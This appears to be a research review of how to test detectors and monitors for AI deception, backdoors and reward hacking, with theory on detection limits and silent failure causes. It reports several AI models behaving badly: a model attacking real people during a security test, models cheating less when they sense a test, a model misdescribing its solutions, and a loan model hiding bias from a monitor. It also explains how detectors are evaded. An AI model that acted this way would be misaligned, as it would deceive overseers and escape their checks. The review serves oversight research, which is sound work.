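It's hard to choose a detector without failures to test it on. Choosing the one that agrees most with the others is unreliable, because detectors that share a blind spot also agree. Low scores on clean data aren't enough either, since a detector that always outputs zero has them but never raises an alarm. Johnston and colleagues found a ratio that predicted whether a detector would work, but computing it required labeled failures.

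Planted failures can stand in for real ones when testing a detector, but the results can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues' main probe performed best in validation, but in a different coding environment it performed far worse than an alternative.

A few labels of the right kind can greatly improve a detector. Chen and colleagues' detector had failed on unfamiliar harmless text, but adjusting it with labels for only 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar examples restored its performance.

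Choosing the better of two detectors takes fewer labeled failures than measuring the recall of one. Suppose one detector catches 80% of failures, another catches 60%, and their misses are independent. An engineer who tests both on 10 labeled failures and picks the one that catches more, flipping a coin if they tie, will choose correctly about 84% of the time. With 30 failures, this rises to about 96%. Measuring the chosen detector's recall requires new failures, because it may have won partly by luck on the failures used to choose it. If it catches all of 10 new failures, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is at least 74%.

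### Why trustworthy examples of deception are missing

All of this assumes that someone can tell which cases are failures. That is straightforward for planted backdoors, but so hard for strategic deception that Smith and colleagues consider designing trustworthy tests the main bottleneck in research on AI deception.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Safety researchers most want to detect the last kind. Behavior can look the same at different levels of the scale. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that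 whining opens the door.

The same ambiguity affects a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring some nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons or picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further experiments. Until those are done, it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag the summaries.

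Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says false things while playing a character may not be trying to deceive anyone. One prompt in MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. This is only limited evidence that Gemini doubted the scenarios while responding to them, since a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

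Some apparent lies are closer to following instructions than to deception. A user told Gemma 3 27B to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and explained that it had done so deliberately. The explanation makes it unlikely that the model meant to deceive the user, although it may have wanted to and done it badly.

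A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept giving Qwen as its identity, and they found it very hard to get a different answer. By contrast, a model playing a character from MASK almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If they are right, Gemini's false answer was honest, and a detector would be correct not to flag it. A benchmark that took Gemini's usual answer as its belief would count that as a miss.

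People usually infer what others believe from their actions and goals. A dog that creeps toward an unguarded plate probably believes there is food on it, because dogs want food. This is harder with a chatbot, because its goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are words. Asking it again is a weak test, because a model that is keeping up a lie will probably repeat it.

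### Five ways around the missing examples

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are useful and none is enough.

Researchers could try to detect statements the model believes are false, rather than deception itself. Such statements are easier to elicit, and a deceptive model will often have to make some. But labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may believe its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. A detector of false statements would also miss lies by omission, which made up many of the spontaneous lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests.

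Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought. It is easy to label a transcript in which the model writes that it intends to mislead the user. But this method counts all unstated deception as honest, so it can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of text about deception. In 2025, Smith and colleagues could reply that models struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, but that reply is weaker now. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Although these were math problems, a model that can do this much reasoning unseen may also be able to plan a lie.

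Fine-tuning seems to offer more control. Researchers can train a model on invented documents until it believes a chosen fact, then train it to lie about that fact. The training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the fact is implausible. Researchers would normally check by asking the model, but this no longer works once it has learned to hide the belief. One solution is to choose beliefs that affect more than the model's answers about them. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may write differently for her even if it denies believing this.

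Researchers could also study failures that arise naturally in agents, whose actions reveal more than words do. These cases are realistic but have many possible explanations. For example, during a 2026 security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation. In these runs, the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It is hard to say what the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the bad behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons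 that nothing is real. This helps with testing detectors because people can agree on what the model did without agreeing on why.

The last workaround is to build detectors on simple lies and hope they also catch strategic ones. Nobody can currently test whether they do, and a company is unlikely to pause a profitable model because of an alarm from a detector that has never demonstrably caught a strategic lie.

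Their argument is about measurement, so it doesn't show that any particular detector is bad. It also applies less to backdoors and reward hacking, where researchers can often establish the facts without knowing the model's motives. For example, Wang, Joshi and colleagues could label a hack by removing the loophole and seeing whether the answer still earned the reward.

### When the model suspects a test

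Tests may also be unreliable if models can recognize them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Awareness doesn't make a test less reliable if the model's behavior stays the same.

Models now commonly recognize that they may be in a test. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure was 43% in Anthropic's own audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that audit used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's internal state connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema points out,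 Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the share of runs in which it took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

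If the effect is general, a developer who runs 1,000 obvious tests would see about 70 cheats and expect the same rate in real use, where there might be 340 per 1,000. The developer would also have fewer natural failures for measuring recall, and those might not be typical. Planted backdoors would be less affected, because they usually respond to a trigger whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test, but researchers also learn the least about deception from them.

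The same experiments show how a reviewer can mistake real failures for false alarms. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and concluded from the model's explanations that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use different numbers from those in its code. A reviewer who checks alarms by reading the model's explanations could therefore record a true alarm as false and raise the threshold, causing the detector to miss more failures.

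An improved test score is now ambiguous too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, newer models behaved better than it had. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated. Similarly, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game published alignment benchmarks. Private tests help with this, and METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) drew partly on preliminary results from unreleased evaluations.

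These doubts affect how far people can trust a company's assurance that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment (harmful goals or behavior) that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and an assessment of the current models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

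Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The reviewers had less access than Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but measuring the recall of the company's tests requires running them on models with known flaws.

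## Why a detector can fail without any sign

An operator who has no model with known flaws can judge a detector only by its alarms, which reveal little about what share of failures it misses. Some failures also look so much like normal cases in a given signal that no detector relying on that signal can catch them.

Let P be the distribution of the signal over normal cases and Q its distribution over failures. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of signal values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

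A detector flags the cases whose signal falls in some set A. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its recall is Q(A), so

recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

A detector that decides partly at random is an average of detectors like this, so the bound holds for it too. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), Sadasivan and colleagues applied the inequality in 2023 to detectors of AI-written text. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) applies it to monitors that each see only one fragment of an attack.

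If the distance is 0.05 and the operator allows a false positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 6%, however much data or computing went into the detector. A detector can come close to this limit if 5% of failures give a signal that normal cases never give and the rest look exactly like normal cases. Flagging that 5%, plus a random 1% of everything else, gives a recall of 5.95%. At every threshold, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.05, so AUROC can't exceed 0.549.

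The bound applies to judging one case at a time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that the distance for batches of m independent cases can be as high as 1 − (1 − TV)ᵐ. If the distance for a single case is 0.05, the distance between 100 failures and 100 normal cases can be as high as about 0.99. A batch test might therefore succeed where no online detector could, even if only some of the cases in the batch are failures. Rare failures remain hard to detect, though, because if one case in 1,000 is a failure, the same formula limits the distance for a batch of 100 to about 0.005.

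### What the operator sees

In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 failures, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,089 alarms if its recall is 90% and about 10,005 if its recall is 6%. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 100, so in either case the operator sees alarms on about 1% of transcripts, as expected.

An operator who checks every alarm still can't tell how many failures the detector missed. If the operator confirms six failures, the detector may be good and only six or seven failures occurred, or it may have missed 94 others.

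### When normal examples are enough

The bound describes the best detector anyone could build with full knowledge of P and Q, but an engineer with only a trusted set knows nothing about Q. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar cases from normal examples alone.

In this framework, a problem consists of a normal distribution, a failure distribution and an unknown share of failures, anywhere from 0 to just below 1. An algorithm receives n normal examples and chooses a detector from a fixed family. Detection is learnable for a collection of problems if, as n grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the family at a rate that holds for every problem in the collection.

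One of their assumptions is about the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. The table gives their main results for a single class of normal cases.

| Problems in the collection | Assumptions | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| All possible problems | The family has at least two different detectors | No |
| At least one problem in which normal cases and failures overlap | The detectors are fully connected neural networks, or apply a threshold to a standard score from one | No |
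| All problems without overlap | The VC dimension is finite, some detector flags any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept | No |
| All problems without overlap | The detectors are fully connected networks of a suitable size | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Problems with finitely many normal distributions | The inputs are bounded | Only if one detector can be nearly the best in the family on normal cases and on every possible kind of failure at once |

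To see why overlap matters, suppose that 10% of normal cases and 90% of failures have a certain signal value. If 1% of cases are failures, accepting that value causes errors in 0.9% of cases and flagging it causes errors in 9.9%, so the detector should accept it. If half of the cases are failures, accepting the value causes errors in 45% and flagging it in 5%, so the detector should flag it. The trusted set is the same in both situations, so the algorithm can't use it to decide whether to accept or flag the value.

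An engineer could avoid this problem by holding the false positive rate constant, but still couldn't tell from the trusted set which 1% of normal cases most resemble the failures. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of failures.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible failure, but they don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular failure. Detection also becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem. Even then, detection is not always learnable when failures and normal cases don't overlap. It is learnable if failures are also always at least some fixed distance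 from normal cases, or if either distribution also has a sufficiently smooth density.

Mahalanobis distance also works only if failures are far from normal cases. Without an example of strategic deception, an engineer can't check whether this is true.

### When a defender can catch a backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reach more hopeful results by limiting how an attacker can choose a backdoor. They define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

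1. An attacker who knows the detection method chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a given family.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same family. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

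The defender sees the function's full description. With unlimited computing, the highest probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where VC is the family's VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor" as that dimension grows. The backdoor is therefore detectable with near certainty if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender learns a replacement function from a random sample of the suspect's own answers. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no answer that the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the replacements on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect's answer, the defender raises an alarm. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes the answer to one input in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000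 inputs, and the proof guarantees success about 98.5% of the time.

This version of the strategy takes exponential time, but the defender can run in polynomial time if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the family from examples and ε is small enough. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in the family of all polynomial-size circuits.

That last result involves an attacker who writes the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences a model only through the labels of poisoned training data has no such advantage. A defender with as many labeled triggers as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. But those triggers are positive examples, which the defender usually lacks.

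Examining how a function computes its output can take much less computation than learning a replacement. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an output. Suppose that two trees give different outputs for an input, each after 10 tests. They also differ on every other input with the same test results, which is at least one in 2²⁰ inputs, or about one in a million, if all inputs are equally likely. A rarer backdoor must therefore send its trigger down a longer path in at least one of the trees. Random inputs seldom take long paths in a tree of moderate size, so Christiano and colleagues' detector flags inputs that do.

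They compare a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere to a backdoored model, but they note that nothing makes its "trigger" random, because its training and architecture determine when it misbehaves. Learning a replacement may also not help, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They consider methods like the one for decision trees more promising but have few examples of them.

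### Five causes of silence

A detector can miss failures silently for at least five reasons. Running it again on planted failures can expose any of them, but only for failures similar to the planted ones. The table lists other routine checks.

| Cause | Check that can reveal it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves no trace in the signal | None that uses only this signal | Every failure of this kind |
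| The trusted set already contains the failure | Read the highest-scoring trusted cases and compare with a trusted set from another source | A failure that scores as normal in every source |
| The inputs or the model have changed | Regularly score known clean cases, both old and new | A change that affects only the failures |
| The detector tracks something that merely accompanied the failure in tests | Test cases that have the accompanying feature without the failure, and the reverse | Features that nobody thought to vary |
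| Training has pushed the model away from what the detector measures | Compare with a detector that played no part in training | A change that affects both detectors |

### The failure leaves no trace

More data or a larger detector won't distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to every test the detector can run. *SIFT* (2026) proves this for monitors of a model's reasoning. Semantic entropy, for example, can't distinguish a lie that a model repeats in every sample from a consistent true answer.

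In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a test in which the total variation distance is known exactly. An assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail, such as an address, and a monitor must decide whether it belongs to another customer. When the right and wrong addresses are equally plausible, the distance is 0 and every monitor performs at chance. Asking language models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customers' data had been different didn't help, and their balanced accuracy was 50.4%. Rerunning the request with different data and telling the monitor to compare the two answers raised this to 90.0%, because the rerun supplied a new signal.

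A detector may also fail to use a trace that exists. In another version of Xu's test, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. The distance was then 1, and a 20-line program made no mistakes, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models what to check closed most of the gap. These were older models, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may do better.

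Newer agents have a similar problem with checks they write themselves. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs for tasks such as playing arcade games and managing servers. The agents also wrote checks that should raise an alarm if a program's assumptions stopped holding. The researchers then changed the environment until the programs failed. In four of five domains, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures.

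The failures were often easy to see in the programs' records. In three of those domains, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed 7% to 9% of the failures. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back to make repairs only if a check broke, the checks in its new programs missed 6% of failures in one game, down from 69%. An engineer should therefore try other signals before concluding that a failure is undetectable.

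Tests that look only at a model's outputs may show no sign of a failure because its trigger never came up. If one test prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The same trigger can be common in real use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

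If a failure leaves no trace in any available signal and nobody can plant an example of it, no routine check will reveal that the detector is missing it.

### The failure is already in the trusted set

Contamination, meaning unnoticed failures among the trusted cases, can badly weaken a detector just by raising its threshold. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of 1,000 trusted cases. If the ten highest-scoring cases are unnoticed failures, the threshold ends up among the failures' scores, where it flags few failures and almost no normal cases. The resulting low false positive rate would look like evidence that the detector works.

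Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested a probe that flags harmful prompts. When they deliberately contaminated 1% of the 1,000 reference prompts used to set its threshold, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Reading the ten highest-scoring cases would expose this kind of contamination, but it would miss failures that score as normal. Failures might score that way if a deceptive model had produced the whole trusted set.

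### The baseline no longer describes normal use

Suppose a detector's scores for normal cases follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for failures average 3 with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. An update to the model then lowers every score by 1. The false positive rate falls to 0.04% and recall falls to 37%, but AUROC stays at 0.98 because the ranking hasn't changed. The operator sees fewer alarms and may mistake this for an improvement.

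Scoring known clean cases again would reveal the shift, and lowering the threshold to 1.33 would correct for it. But if only the failures' average score changes, from 3 to 1, recall falls to 9% while clean cases score the same as before.

Shire and Kim found such shifts in real updates. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. An operator would probably notice a large increase in false alarms, so the one large decrease is the better example of a silent change.

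They also compared ways of noticing the problem. In the first phase of the study, a check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A second check, which estimated the new rate from the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts, caught 91.8% and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The second check needs no new labels, but it does not measure recall.

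Some updates also damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found large drops in AUROC in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning and in about 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely.

Inputs can drift while the model stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such changes a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one collection of math problems had an AUROC of 63.0% on another. A probe that compares activations with those of fixed reference examples scored 75.3%.

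A drift alarm doesn't measure whether a detector still works. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested several alarms on a model that estimates the state of a radio channel. An alarm based on changes in activations went off in 58% of the periods when the model's estimates had become much worse, but also in 34% of harmless periods. An alarm based on the model's error on held-out data went off in 82% of the bad periods and 9% of the harmless ones, but this method isn't available for strategic deception, where nobody can measure the error directly.

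Other drift alarms also react to harmless changes. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) found that changes in either genuine or fake recordings triggered alerts. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a general monitor that learned from 20 normal runs caught most failures in three domains but raised alarms for 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. An operator who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

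### The detector tracks something that accompanied the failure in tests

The names Alice and Bob were an accidental clue of this kind. A feature more salient than truth can mislead a probe in the same way. A high test score doesn't rule this out. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

People and models can overlook such clues when they check a test. Two leading language models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's test, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could have done well just by flagging large values. Xu found this only by thinking to count that feature, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's own findings.

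Narrow tests make a detector's failures harder to notice. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that most evaluations used simple, visible triggers. In its own experiments, success on simple benchmarks did not carry over to realistic ones.

### Training has moved the model away from the detector

A model trained against a detector's score may lose the feature the detector measures but keep the bad behavior. The detector then raises fewer alarms, just as it would if training had removed the behavior. A second detector kept out of training can reveal the difference, as HackTrace did when a word-frequency detector stopped recognizing hacks. But the second detector is no longer independent once developers use it to choose between training runs.

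People can also defeat activation-based detectors on purpose. In some of Shire and Kim's tests, a malicious update reduced detection of one category of harmful prompts without setting off either the AUROC check or the check on harmless prompts. Rerunning labeled harmful prompts from every category revealed the drop. This works because people can recognize and label harmful prompts, but they can't yet do the same reliably for strategic deception.
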